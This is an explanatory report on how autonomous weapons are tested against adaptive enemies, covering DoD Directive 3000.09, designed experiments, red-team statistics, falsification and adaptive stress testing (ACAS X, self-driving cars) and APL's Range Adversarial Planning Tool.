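# Testing autonomous weapons against adaptive and intelligent adversaries

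## How autonomous weapons are tested and what the rules require about adaptive enemies

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that searches an area and picks a tank to attack is one example. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, as long as they need no further input to pick a target and attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a tank its operator chose.

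An early example of an autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radars. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, another, the Russian V2U, entered use in February 2025 and can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on how a military uses it. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but their operators reportedly make the final decision to attack, so the drones are semi-autonomous in practice.

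### Testing and the designed experiment

Militaries test weapons in two broad stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and fix them while the design can still change. In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon under realistic conditions before it enters operational use (fielding). In the Pentagon, a research and engineering office oversees developmental testing. A separate office (the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the largest programmes' test plans. The "system under test" is the weapon being evaluated, including its software.

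Much of this work follows a statistical plan, and an ordinary guided anti-tank missile is enough to show how one works. Suppose the testers want to know how accuracy depends on range, light and target movement. Each of these is a factor, a condition the tester sets. Each factor takes two values, or levels: 2 or 4 kilometres, day or night, a stationary or a moving target. One firing under one combination of levels is a run. The quantity the testers record after each run, here the miss distance in metres, is the response. Three factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so eight firings cover them all. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

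| Range and light | Stationary target | Moving target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km, day | 0.4 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 km, night | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 4 km, day | 0.6 m | 1.4 m |
| 4 km, night | 0.8 m | 1.6 m |

The average miss is 1.2 metres against moving targets and 0.6 metres against stationary ones, so movement adds 0.6 metres. The same subtraction gives 0.4 metres for the longer range and 0.2 metres for darkness. Varying the factors together instead of one at a time lets each estimate use all eight firings. The table also shows that movement adds 0.4 metres at the short range and 0.8 metres at the long one, a combined effect that separate tests would not have revealed.

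In a designed experiment, testers choose the combinations of factor levels, the order and the number of runs in advance so that they can estimate each factor's effect. They usually repeat some runs, because two firings under identical conditions do not land in the same spot, and shuffle the order so that they do not mistake the effect of a rising wind for an effect of range.

Tests of an autonomous weapon partly measure how it makes decisions. In computer science, a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent, human or machine, does in each situation it can observe. The weapon's targeting software carries out a policy, and so does a gun crew following its drill. Programmers can write a policy by hand or obtain one through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. Learning this way often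 takes far more trials than anyone could stage with real aircraft, so the trials usually run in simulation, using a computer model of the weapon, its surroundings and its opponent.

### Why an enemy differs from the weather

A tester can measure how much fog degrades a weapon's camera by flying the weapon in fog. Enemy countermeasures are harder to test against because, unlike fog, they become more common when they work. A radar crew facing drones like the Harpy may at first leave its radar on and lose it. Other crews learn from the loss that the drone homes on emissions, and they switch off their radars when one approaches or put a cheap transmitter in an empty field. A test in which the radar always stayed on would have predicted the drone's results well for the opening days of a war but badly after that.

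An adaptive adversary is an opponent that changes its behaviour in response to what it learns about the system. Testers can add jamming, decoys or radar silence to their plan as further factors, but they cannot know in advance how often each will occur, since the enemy will favour whichever works best. They also cannot be sure that their list contains the tactic the enemy will eventually find. The enemy can find it quickly, too. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) describe militaries in the war in Ukraine adapting platforms, software and electronic warfare within days.

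Weapons have always faced thinking enemies, but autonomy shifts the job of responding to them from the operator to the weapon. An operator who sees missile after missile chase a decoy can stop firing, whereas a weapon without an operator can only follow its policy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the absence of continuous human control as a key difficulty of testing such systems, and says that responsibility for safety moves from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester. It also lists the difficulty that nobody knows how opaque software and AI components will perform in untested scenarios. With weather, this is a gap in the data, but an adaptive adversary has a reason to look for those scenarios.

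### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated, in realistic settings, "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The words "realistic and practicable" narrow the requirement, since they seem to mean that testers need not consider an enemy with unlimited means. "Adaptive" is harder to interpret. The glossary defines an operator, a failure and even a state transition matrix, but not an adaptive adversary. The directive also doesn't specify how much the opponent in a test should know about the weapon, or how long it should have to learn.

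The directive's testing requirement applies more widely than its better-known approval process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to one of a few exempt categories. These include semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of operator-supervised defensive system, such as those that protect a base or a ship from incoming attack. Exempt weapons must still pass tests against adaptive adversaries, whatever acquisition route they take. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover testing. A separate legal review determines whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon at all. Wood and Hamilton point out that all of these processes draw on the same evidence.

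The directive's definition of failure also includes loss of function caused by enemy jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and other countermeasures. A weapon that attacks a decoy has therefore failed, even if every component worked as designed. For systems with AI, testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data, and the senior officials check this before fielding. This requirement implies, at least, that the first version will not stay adequate.

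Fast reprogramming is not enough, because each software change needs its own testing. Wood and Hamilton argue that this testing can take longer than a supplier needs to develop the next version, and that small changes to a training dataset can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it faces countermeasures substantially different from those expected for the original and therefore falls outside what the officials approved. This clause doesn't cover unmodified weapons. If their enemies change, the directive relies on monitoring after fielding, which is supposed to identify when changes in the operational environment call for more tests.

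The wording is also inconsistent, which matters for compliance. The testing section requires performance against adaptive adversaries, but the checklist for the senior officials covers only whether tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". A programme could cover possible adversary actions with a fixed list of jammers and decoys, each a level in a designed experiment. Those tests would show little about how the weapon performs against an adaptive adversary, because nothing on the list reacts to the weapon.

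### Revision in 2026 and the rules elsewhere

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. "Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.

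The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. No replacement text appears to be public, and Wood and Hamilton still treated the existing review as in force on 23 September. The 2023 wording is therefore the safest guide to what the rule requires.

The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also calls for rigorous testing and gives the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. This definition does not distinguish circumstances that arise by chance, such as fog, from those an enemy chooses. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense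 to ask what would offset the risks if a revision compressed testing.

Congress may write the requirement into law whatever the department decides. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A smaller office could still certify compliance, but a capable test opponent requires people and range time, and a cut of that size would threaten both.

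Comparable wording from other governments is harder to find. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, presents the American wording alongside that of Britain and NATO, which concerns people on the weapon's own side and does not mention the enemy. British policy calls for appropriate human oversight, and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility.

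### The official advice on adversarial testing

The directive lets testers choose their methods. In September 2025, the Department of Defense published a guidebook for them, intended mainly for government teams that do developmental testing. Its advice is not binding. One method it recommends is adversarial testing, a general term for tests in which someone deliberately tries to make the system fail. The people or software that play the enemy in such a test are called the red team.

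The entry on adversarial testing takes up about two of the book's 180 pages before the glossary, compared with seven for statistical test design and eight for modelling and simulation. Page counts are a crude measure, and neighbouring entries cover related topics, including automated searches for the limits of a system's performance and tests that continue after the military has accepted a weapon. Still, two pages is little space for the only listed method named after the adversary.

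The directive requires confidence in how a weapon will perform against an enemy who watches it and adapts. Having a red team does not by itself meet this requirement, because the team may act out behaviour fixed in advance, which produces evidence only about the enemy its planners had in mind.

To close that gap, a tester would have to decide what the red team knows about the weapon at the start, how many engagements it may observe before changing its tactics, and what equipment it can use. Someone would also have to decide how badly the weapon can perform against the red team and still count as working "as anticipated". The directive specifies none of this, and two pages of general advice leave little room to specify it for weapons as different as a radar-hunting drone and an armed boat. One programme could spend an afternoon testing against a red team that had never seen the weapon, while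 another could spend months against a team with full access to the software. Both could report that they had tested against an adaptive adversary, and the directive includes no measure for distinguishing the two reports.

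## What a designed experiment assumes about the enemy

Testers have long treated enemy tactics as levels in a designed experiment. The National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing* describes a plan of this kind from the 1990s, for an American missile that released 13 small homing weapons over a column of tanks. The Army had eight missiles to fire. Its plan varied the "threat environment" just as it varied the range, the time of day and the tank formation, using three threat levels: benign, Level 1 and Level 2 (the most severe).

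Treating the enemy as a factor in a designed experiment assumes that the tester sets the factor's levels, the weapon responds consistently to each level, no run affects a later one, and an average over the levels is meaningful. All four assumptions are reasonable for darkness, but an opponent who learns can violate each of them.

### Levels, stable responses and separate runs

When a test plan calls for decoys, the testers put out decoys they own in places they chose, whether or not the decoys work. In a war, the enemy makes those choices. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) concede in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that testers may be unable to define an advanced adversary's capabilities in advance.

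Some testers control the enemy on purpose. *Merging Operational Realism with DOE Methods in Operational Testing* (Dunn and Fowler, 2012) describes how the US Army Evaluation Center fitted a designed experiment around realistic missions for a scout vehicle. The scouts had "free play", meaning they could respond to events as they saw fit. The soldiers playing the enemy were to act as a "challenging enabler, not competitor". They made contact when the test team told them to, and fought hard within the limits of that encounter. The team needed results from day and night, with the vehicle's sensor both set up and packed away, and an enemy who preferred to stay hidden would have left some of those conditions untested. This arrangement is good for testing whether a crew can set up a sensor in the dark, but it takes away the enemy's decision about whether and how to fight, which is where most adaptation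 would show.

Even if testers foresee a countermeasure and include it as a level in the experiment, the enemy can change it later. Suppose decoys cut a weapon's success rate by 20 percentage points in a March test. By September the enemy may have heated the decoys or made them move, and the March estimate would then describe decoys the enemy no longer uses.

Economists have the same problem when people respond to new rules. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (Toulis and Parkes, 2015) gives the example of a website that auctions advertising space and raises its minimum price. Revenue may rise at first, while advertisers still bid as before. Later they lower their bids or move to another site, and revenue may end up below where it started. An experiment that stops early measures only the rise. The paper defines the long-term effect as the difference between the result if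 everyone faced the new rule and the result if everyone faced the old one, both measured after behaviour has settled.

They estimate that difference from a short experiment by adding a model of how people choose and another of how their behaviour changes over time. They acknowledge that the accuracy of such models is unsettled, and the method needs a fixed, finite list of possible behaviours. It would be harder to apply to a weapon because advertisers leave a large record of bids, but nobody has a record of how an enemy adapted to a weapon that has not yet entered service. The two sides may also keep adapting to each other, so that their behaviour never settles.

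The requirement that runs stay separate is formally called the stable unit treatment value assumption. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) states that the outcome for one unit must not depend on the outcomes of other units under different treatments. In a drone test, the unit is a sortie (one flight against the enemy). If the same red team flies twelve sorties, its choices in the twelfth depend on what it saw in the first eleven.

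The US Army met this problem when it planned a test comparing a force equipped with the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, with a light infantry force without it. The National Academies' *Statistical Design*, a review of the plan, warned that learning by the players could be mistaken for a difference between the two forces. If an opposing force fought the light infantry first, it would have more practice by the time it met the Strykers, and the Strykers would look worse than they were. The review proposed four separate groups of players, one for each force and one for each force's opponent, or teams that alternated between the two systems. The Army then adopted separate player teams for the Stryker and light infantry forces, according to the National Research Council's *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation*.

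Using separate red teams makes the comparison fairer, but it treats learning as contamination, and a tester who has to show performance against adaptive adversaries needs to measure that learning. Shuffling the order of the runs has a similar drawback. It spreads the red team's growing experience evenly over the conditions, so the estimates describe an opponent with moderate experience, more than an enemy has on the first day and less than it has by the third month. The tester also can't reset the red team between runs, as a drug trial can by waiting for one drug to leave the patient's body before giving another, because the team will remember the weaknesses it has found.

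### When the average picks the wrong behaviour

Suppose an interceptor drone defends a base against attacking drones. Its software can run either of two behaviours, and the attackers can either release decoys or approach low over the ground. The figures below are invented success rates for the interceptor.

| | Against decoys | Against a low approach | Average | If the enemy learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
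| Behaviour 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Behaviour 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

A balanced test has the same number of sorties in each of the four combinations. Behaviour 1 averages 60% and behaviour 2 averages 50%, so a tester who goes by the averages picks behaviour 1. The attackers can respond without seeing the software, just by noticing that the drones flying low get through more often.

A best response is the policy that does best against a given, fixed policy of the other side. The attackers' best response to behaviour 1 is to fly low every time, which cuts the interceptor's success to 30%. Their best response to behaviour 2 is to use decoys every time, which leaves it at 40%. The behaviour that lost the test is therefore the better one to have against an enemy who learns. (An interceptor that switches unpredictably between the two can guarantee itself more than either.)

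Different weights would not solve the problem, because the share of attacks with decoys depends on which behaviour the base is using. Behaviour 1 is better as long as the attackers use decoys in more than 37.5% of their attacks, and a balanced test in effect assumes 50%. Planners could instead use an intelligence estimate, say 70%, much as the Army planned the Stryker test by allotting missions in proportion to expected use in the field. But the share may well be 70% before the base installs behaviour 1 and close to zero a few weeks later.

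The National Academies' 1990s review noted that averages can mislead even when the enemy doesn't learn. Its example was a 60% hit rate, which can come from a weapon that hits 60% of the time in every environment, or from one that always hits in 60% of environments and never hits in the rest. Both weapons may hit equally often over a year if the environments are kinds of weather, but the second weapon's hit rate falls to zero if the enemy can choose the environment.

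The four measured success rates are still correct, and they are what the tester needs to work out the best responses. An ordinary analysis of the experiment would show that behaviour 1 leads by 50 points against decoys and trails by 30 against a low approach. The error comes from reducing the table to one number per behaviour.

### Ways to include an opponent in the design

The simplest option is to script each enemy tactic and treat the scripts as levels of a fixed factor, which means the tester wants to draw conclusions only about those scripts. The tester can then estimate how the weapon performs against each script and how the script interacts with other conditions, such as darkness.

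Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, ran a simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which defending drones tried to intercept scripted intruders before they reached a valuable target. Allen compared ordinary defensive tactics with tactics that plan as if the intruders were rational and would respond. When the intruders could make evasive manoeuvres, the new tactics raised the estimated rate of successful defence from 94.6% to 96.8%, which cut failures by about 41%. However, the simulated intruders had no information about the defenders and did not react to them. The result is good evidence about intruders that weave on their way to a target, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain would remain against intruders that watch the defenders and change course.

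Another option is to let real red teams choose their tactics and treat the team as a random factor. A factor is random when the tester regards its levels as a sample and wants conclusions about others like them. Medlin, Haman and colleagues (2019), in *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, recommend models that combine fixed and random factors for data from operational tests. In their example, as summarised by Mobility Engineering, a drone locates ships by radar, and the test measures the location error at a range of distances over six days. Distance is a fixed factor because the tester wants to know its effect. Day is a random factor because the tester has no interest in those six days in particular, but measurements from the same day resemble each other because of the sea and air conditions.

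If red teams replace days in such a model, it estimates the average result across teams and how much the teams differ, and can then predict a range of results for a new team. The prediction assumes that the tested teams are roughly a random sample of future enemies, but teams that one military recruits and trains are more like a sample of that military. Three teams are also too few to estimate the standard deviation between teams precisely. Even if the tester knew each team's true average exactly, and these averages followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval would run from about half the estimate to six times it.

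Testers can also divide free play into blocks, which are groups of runs that share their circumstances, such as one day on one range. They assign a software version to each block at random and let the red team do what it likes within the block. According to CHANCE's *Informing the Warfighter*, before the Pentagon issued guidance on designed experiments in 2010, testers often used free play in a looser sense, with little control over any of the conditions. Blocks restore enough control to compare the software versions against an opponent who makes choices, and the records show which tactics that opponent preferred.

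Trials in which the red team chooses its own tactics do not isolate the effect of each tactic. A red team might release decoys only on clear days, when they look most convincing. Sorties with decoys would then differ from the others in both weather and tactics, and a simple comparison would mix the two effects. Scripted trials avoid this problem because the tester decides when to use each tactic.

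A tester can measure learning by making the order of the runs a factor. For tests in which people attack a computer system, Gilmore, Avery and colleagues (2022), in *Thoughts on Applying Design of Experiments (DOE) to Cyber Testing*, suggest randomizing as far as possible, collecting enough data, and including terms for time and for the person in the statistical model. In the interceptor example, a red team that starts with an even mix of tactics and gradually moves to low approaches would lower the rate of behaviour 1 from 60% to 30%. If the rate falls steadily over 20 sorties, the 45% average hides the decline, but a model that includes run order recovers it.

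Estimating how much the drone's performance declines as an opposing team learns requires several new teams, each starting from the beginning. With only one team, the tester cannot separate the effect of its learning from that of a change in the weather or the growing skill of the drone's own crew. The estimate also applies only to the number of sorties flown, because a team that has stopped improving by the twentieth sortie may still find a new tactic in the thirtieth.

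### Why 60 sorties can be worth nine

A red team that flies 20 sorties brings the same people, equipment and ideas to each one. It will probably succeed repeatedly with any weakness it has found and keep missing the others. The twentieth sortie therefore adds much less information than a first sortie by a new team.

Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sorties per team and r is the correlation between the results of sorties by the same team. When r is 0, one of a team's results doesn't help predict another, and when r is 1, all of a team's results are the same. Dividing the number of sorties by the design effect gives the number of independent sorties that would carry the same information about the average success rate.

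If three teams fly 20 sorties each and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 60 sorties are equivalent to about 9 independent ones (60 / 6.7). With a measured success rate of 60%, 60 independent sorties would give a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. With nine, the margin is about 32 points, which is too wide to tell a good weapon from a poor one.

Flying more sorties with the same three teams hardly helps. If each team flew 100, the 300 sorties would be worth only about 10 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that figure further. Having twelve teams fly five sorties each would keep the original total of 60, but those sorties would be worth about 27 independent ones.

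The 0.3 correlation is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. The formula is common in education research, where pupils in one class resemble each other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, where the design effect is 1.95. With that design effect, the 60 sorties would be worth about 31 independent ones. Most correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. A higher figure seems plausible for red teams, since pupils usually sit a test separately while a red team follows a common plan and talks about it afterwards. The formula also treats every pair of sorties by a team as equally correlated, which is only roughly true if the team's tactics change as it learns.

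The Stryker plan contained a similar mistake. The Army counted 10,140 potential casualties over 36 missions and calculated that the test had a better than 75% chance of detecting a difference between casualty rates of 13% and 10%. The National Academies' reviewers objected that this calculation probably treated each casualty as independent, although a battle that starts badly tends to produce many. They suggested counting skirmishes, as a compromise between casualties and whole missions.

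The loss applies mainly to the average success rate. If every team flies against both behaviours, differences in general skill largely cancel out when the tester compares the two behaviours, so the comparison can be more precise than the figure of nine suggests. But each team then brings what it learned about one behaviour to its sorties against the other. A tester with few teams has to accept either a noisy comparison between teams or a comparison within teams distorted by learning.

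### What designed experiments do well

Much of this criticism applies to how people use designed experiments, and the alternatives have weaknesses too. A red team left to itself may spend a week on one weakness and never try the weapon at night. A designed experiment covers many conditions for little money. Gilmore and colleagues sketch a plan for testing a hypothetical command system, with 288 combinations of entry point, attacker's starting position, tools, network load and level of defence. Forty attempted break-ins give at least a 77% chance of detecting a large effect of any one factor.

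When testers run only a fraction of the combinations, they cannot tell some effects apart, as Lanus and colleagues explain. Testers usually arrange the plan so that the important effects overlap only with complicated interactions that they expect to be small. This is often a safe assumption for physical systems, but it is riskier with an enemy who is looking for an unusual combination, such as decoys at dusk together with a brief loss of satellite navigation.

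Designed experiments also let testers identify what caused a failure. If an interceptor misses more often on nights when the attackers fly low, its developers need to know whether to improve the night camera or the tracking of low targets. A balanced plan separates the effects of darkness and altitude, but a free-play exercise in which the red team flew low only at night would not. Balance also helps if weather cancels a few missions, because some data remain from every part of the plan.

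Testers can partly address the complaint that the levels are fixed in advance by running experiments in sequence. Gilmore and colleagues propose a broad first stage that looks for potential weaknesses and a second that studies them in detail. The National Academies' reviewers recommended a similar approach for the Army, with a learning phase under conditions harsher than a weapon would typically meet and then a phase that confirms performance. If a red team discovers a tactic during the learning phase, the testers can add it to the confirming phase as a new level. An enemy may still adapt faster than the test plan, from one sortie to the next.

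Gilmore and colleagues also argue that a designed experiment need not eliminate free play. They advise planners to draw up the full design first and then remove whatever the rules of engagement forbid, so that they can see which conditions will go untested. If safety rules prohibit jamming near a civilian airport, for instance, the plan will show that gap, which a general statement that the weapon faced a red team would omit.

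### Coverage of an autonomous weapon's decisions

A more basic objection, which concerns the weapon rather than the enemy, comes from researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argues that designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage of how an autonomous system decides. The system's behaviour depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission and the possible courses of action. These combine in so many ways that testers cannot try even a representative sample.

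A designed experiment tests a few combinations of conditions to learn about many, so a large number of combinations would not by itself make one unworkable. The method assumes that the response varies fairly regularly. If a missile misses by 0.6 metres at 2 kilometres and by 1 metre at 4, an engineer can reasonably expect a miss distance somewhere in between at 3. IDA objects that an autonomous system's decisions are too complex and nonlinear for this kind of inference. A program that recognizes a tank from two angles may mistake it for a lorry from an angle halfway between them.

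Random sampling does not solve the problem either, since it requires knowing how often each situation will occur. Sparrow and colleagues write that these frequencies are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems "even in the absence of an adversary". An enemy who learns would also keep changing those frequencies.

The argument has limits, some of which Sparrow and colleagues set out themselves. It does not apply to simple automation that compares a few sensor readings with a threshold, such as anti-lock brakes, for which ordinary testing still works. It is based on reasoning about how the software in autonomous weapons is built, not on an experiment in which a designed test missed failures that another method found. Even where the argument applies, an experiment can still measure how much decoys reduce an autonomous weapon's success under the tested conditions, but it cannot support the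 claim that no untested condition is much worse.

Sparrow and colleagues want testers to record what happens inside the system, so that they can distinguish errors of perception, reasoning and choice. An interceptor that chases a decoy may have mistaken it for an attacker, or it may have recognized the decoy and chosen badly. Both errors affect the success rate equally, but an enemy would exploit them differently, and only the first requires better recognition. Sparrow and colleagues also call for searching efficiently for situations where the system does badly, but warn that this may not be enough.

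## Searching for the worst conditions compared with facing an opponent

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars already search for situations in which a system performs badly. They call the method falsification, because they are trying to show that the statement "the system meets its requirement" is false. The results so far determine which conditions they test next, unlike in a designed experiment.

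The testers begin by turning the requirement into a score, S. It is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it fails, and its size shows by how much. Suppose an interceptor drone has to stop attackers at least 500 metres from a base. The score could be the distance from the base at which it stopped the closest attacker, minus 500 metres. The testers then list the conditions they can vary, such as the wind, the visibility and the attackers' speed and height, and give each a range. An optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest or highest value of something, picks one combination. A simulator plays out the engagement and returns the score, and the optimiser uses it to pick another combination, moving towards lower scores. In symbols, the task is to

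minimise S(x) over all x in X,

where x is one combination of conditions and X is the set of all combinations the testers allow. If the lowest score is negative, the testers have found a failure that they can replay and study.

The search needs a score that measures how close the system is to failing. If a stronger wind lowers the score from 300 to 40, the optimiser can try even stronger wind next. A pass-or-fail result would be "pass" both times and give the optimiser no basis for choosing stronger wind.

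In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues applied the method to a simulated self-driving car that relied on a camera. The car drives down a one-way street between parked cars while a pedestrian steps out, crosses most of the road and turns back. The search could vary 16 settings, including the colours and models of five cars, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and whether there was fog. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 31 billion combinations, so the team began with 47 simulations in which every pair of values occurred together at least once. They then ran another 153 in a search that started from the most promising of these.

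Crashes were easy to find because the car's control program was simple. The team looked instead for scores close to zero, where the car hits something very slowly or just misses it. Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, their search came closer to zero on average than random sampling did. In one run, the camera software failed to detect a white car ahead, but the self-driving car still steered around it. When the search changed only the positions and the walking speed, the same mistake led to a rear-end collision.

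### The most likely path to a failure

A search for failures can return freak events, since an oncoming driver can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the failure that is most likely to happen. They divide an encounter into short time steps. At step t, the simulation is in a state s_t, which includes everyone's position and speed, and a chance event x_t occurs, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. A statistical model gives the probability of that event, p(x_t | s_t). The task is to

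maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the encounter ends in a failure.

A reinforcement learning program chooses the events. At each step its reward is the logarithm of the event's probability, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end it receives a bonus if the system has failed, and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance. This penalty leads it towards failures before it has found any.

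The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The team had the prototype only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they used the search to choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The seeds determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The simulated sensors were perfect, and the pilots always began to obey a first instruction after five seconds.

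The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The team started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered them towards it, so these figures are not collision rates. When the search found nothing, as in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the team could not tell whether no near collision was possible or the search had missed it.

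Some of the failures showed how the system's parts interact. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, the messages that coordinate each pair conflicted, and all three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

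Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to look for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. This comparison would suit a weapon whose developers have to reprogram it quickly, because the search concentrates on weaknesses in the new version that the old one did not have.

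Later work applied the method to self-driving cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, was more efficient than the tree search used for aircraft and found failures that were more likely to occur.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

Military test ranges can stage few live tests, so they need to choose informative ones. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help choose them. Users describe the environment, the mission and the vehicle, and RAPT then generates scenarios, runs them in simulation and recommends some for live testing (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, 2017).

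RAPT searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result, rather than for the lowest score. The reasoning is that testers learn little from scenarios in which the vehicle is almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed.

*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes a later version of the search. For each untested scenario, the search takes the most similar scenarios already tested and calculates how much their results vary (σ) and how far away they are on average (d). It then runs the scenarios with the highest value of σ^g × d^v. Varied results suggest a boundary nearby, and a large distance means the area is unexplored. The exponents g and v set how much weight each measure gets.

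The main case study was a simulated underwater drone. It had to visit three areas in order, surface in a fourth to transmit data during a set time window, and return to a recovery point without hitting obstacles or entering a no-go area. The search could vary 18 inputs, including the start time, the time window and the positions of the obstacles. Mullins submitted a million simulations chosen by the search and another million spread evenly over the possible inputs. Compared with the even spread, the search put 20% fewer samples on the most common boundary and at least 50% more on the others. The pairs of scenarios it found on opposite sides of a boundary were also 4% to 8% closer together.

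One pair differed mainly in the length of the transmission window. With the longer window, the drone used up fuel trying to get past a barrier and did not finish its mission. With the shorter window, it stopped trying sooner and had enough fuel to finish. But on the way home it became trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its fuel ran low it drove through the no-go area. Few engineers would have guessed that shortening a transmission window could have this effect. The drone's developers had deliberately given it poor decision-making to make every type of outcome occur, so the study is better evidence about RAPT than about any real vehicle.

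In November 2017, the team tested the results at sea, at a US Navy range in Keyport, with a small underwater vehicle running APL's own software as a stand-in. They had simulated 120,000 scenarios but could make only 24 runs in the water, so they chose five pairs of scenarios, with the two in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. The tide data were badly wrong and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated one. To compensate, the team adjusted the time windows in one pair and the starting battery charge in another. Mullins reports that the vehicle showed all the targeted behaviours, although one adjusted scenario ended earlier than predicted and bad weather limited the fifth pair to a single run.

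Despite its name, RAPT tested the drone against barriers, currents and deadlines in these tests, not against a reacting adversary, although its architecture allows for an adversary. The Department of Defense's guidebook accordingly lists the tool under boundary testing rather than adversarial testing.

### What an opponent adds

Using an optimiser to minimise the tester's score means assuming that the enemy's only goal is to lower that score, but real enemies have their own aims. An attacker might send cheap drones at the base just to use up its interceptors. The defenders would stop every drone far away and get an excellent score while running out of interceptors.

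Enemies also have limited resources and knowledge. If X allows up to 50 decoys, the optimiser can use all 50 in every simulation, but an enemy who uses 50 one day may have none left the next. The search in adaptive stress testing can read the state of the simulation or choose its random seeds, whereas an enemy knows only what it has learned from its sensors, spies and earlier losses.

Deception is hard to represent in a search that treats each simulation as a fresh start. An enemy could fly harmless drones past a base every evening until the defenders changed the software to ignore them, and then arm one. Simulating a single evening would not reproduce this failure, so the simulation would have to cover the whole series, including the defenders' decision to change the software.

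The remaining difference is that a combination of conditions x is fully specified before the simulation starts, while an opponent's policy responds to events during the engagement and so can produce a different attack each time.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A base relies on one interceptor drone, which can stop any single attacker while it is in the air. Once an hour it lands for three minutes to change its battery, at a random moment so that nobody can learn the timetable. The testers use an optimiser to search for the attacker's height, speed, direction and arrival time that give the interceptor its lowest average success rate. Whatever arrival time the optimiser picks, the interceptor is on the ground in only about 5% of simulations (3 / 60), so the lowest average it can find is about 95%. The testers may well conclude that the base is safe.

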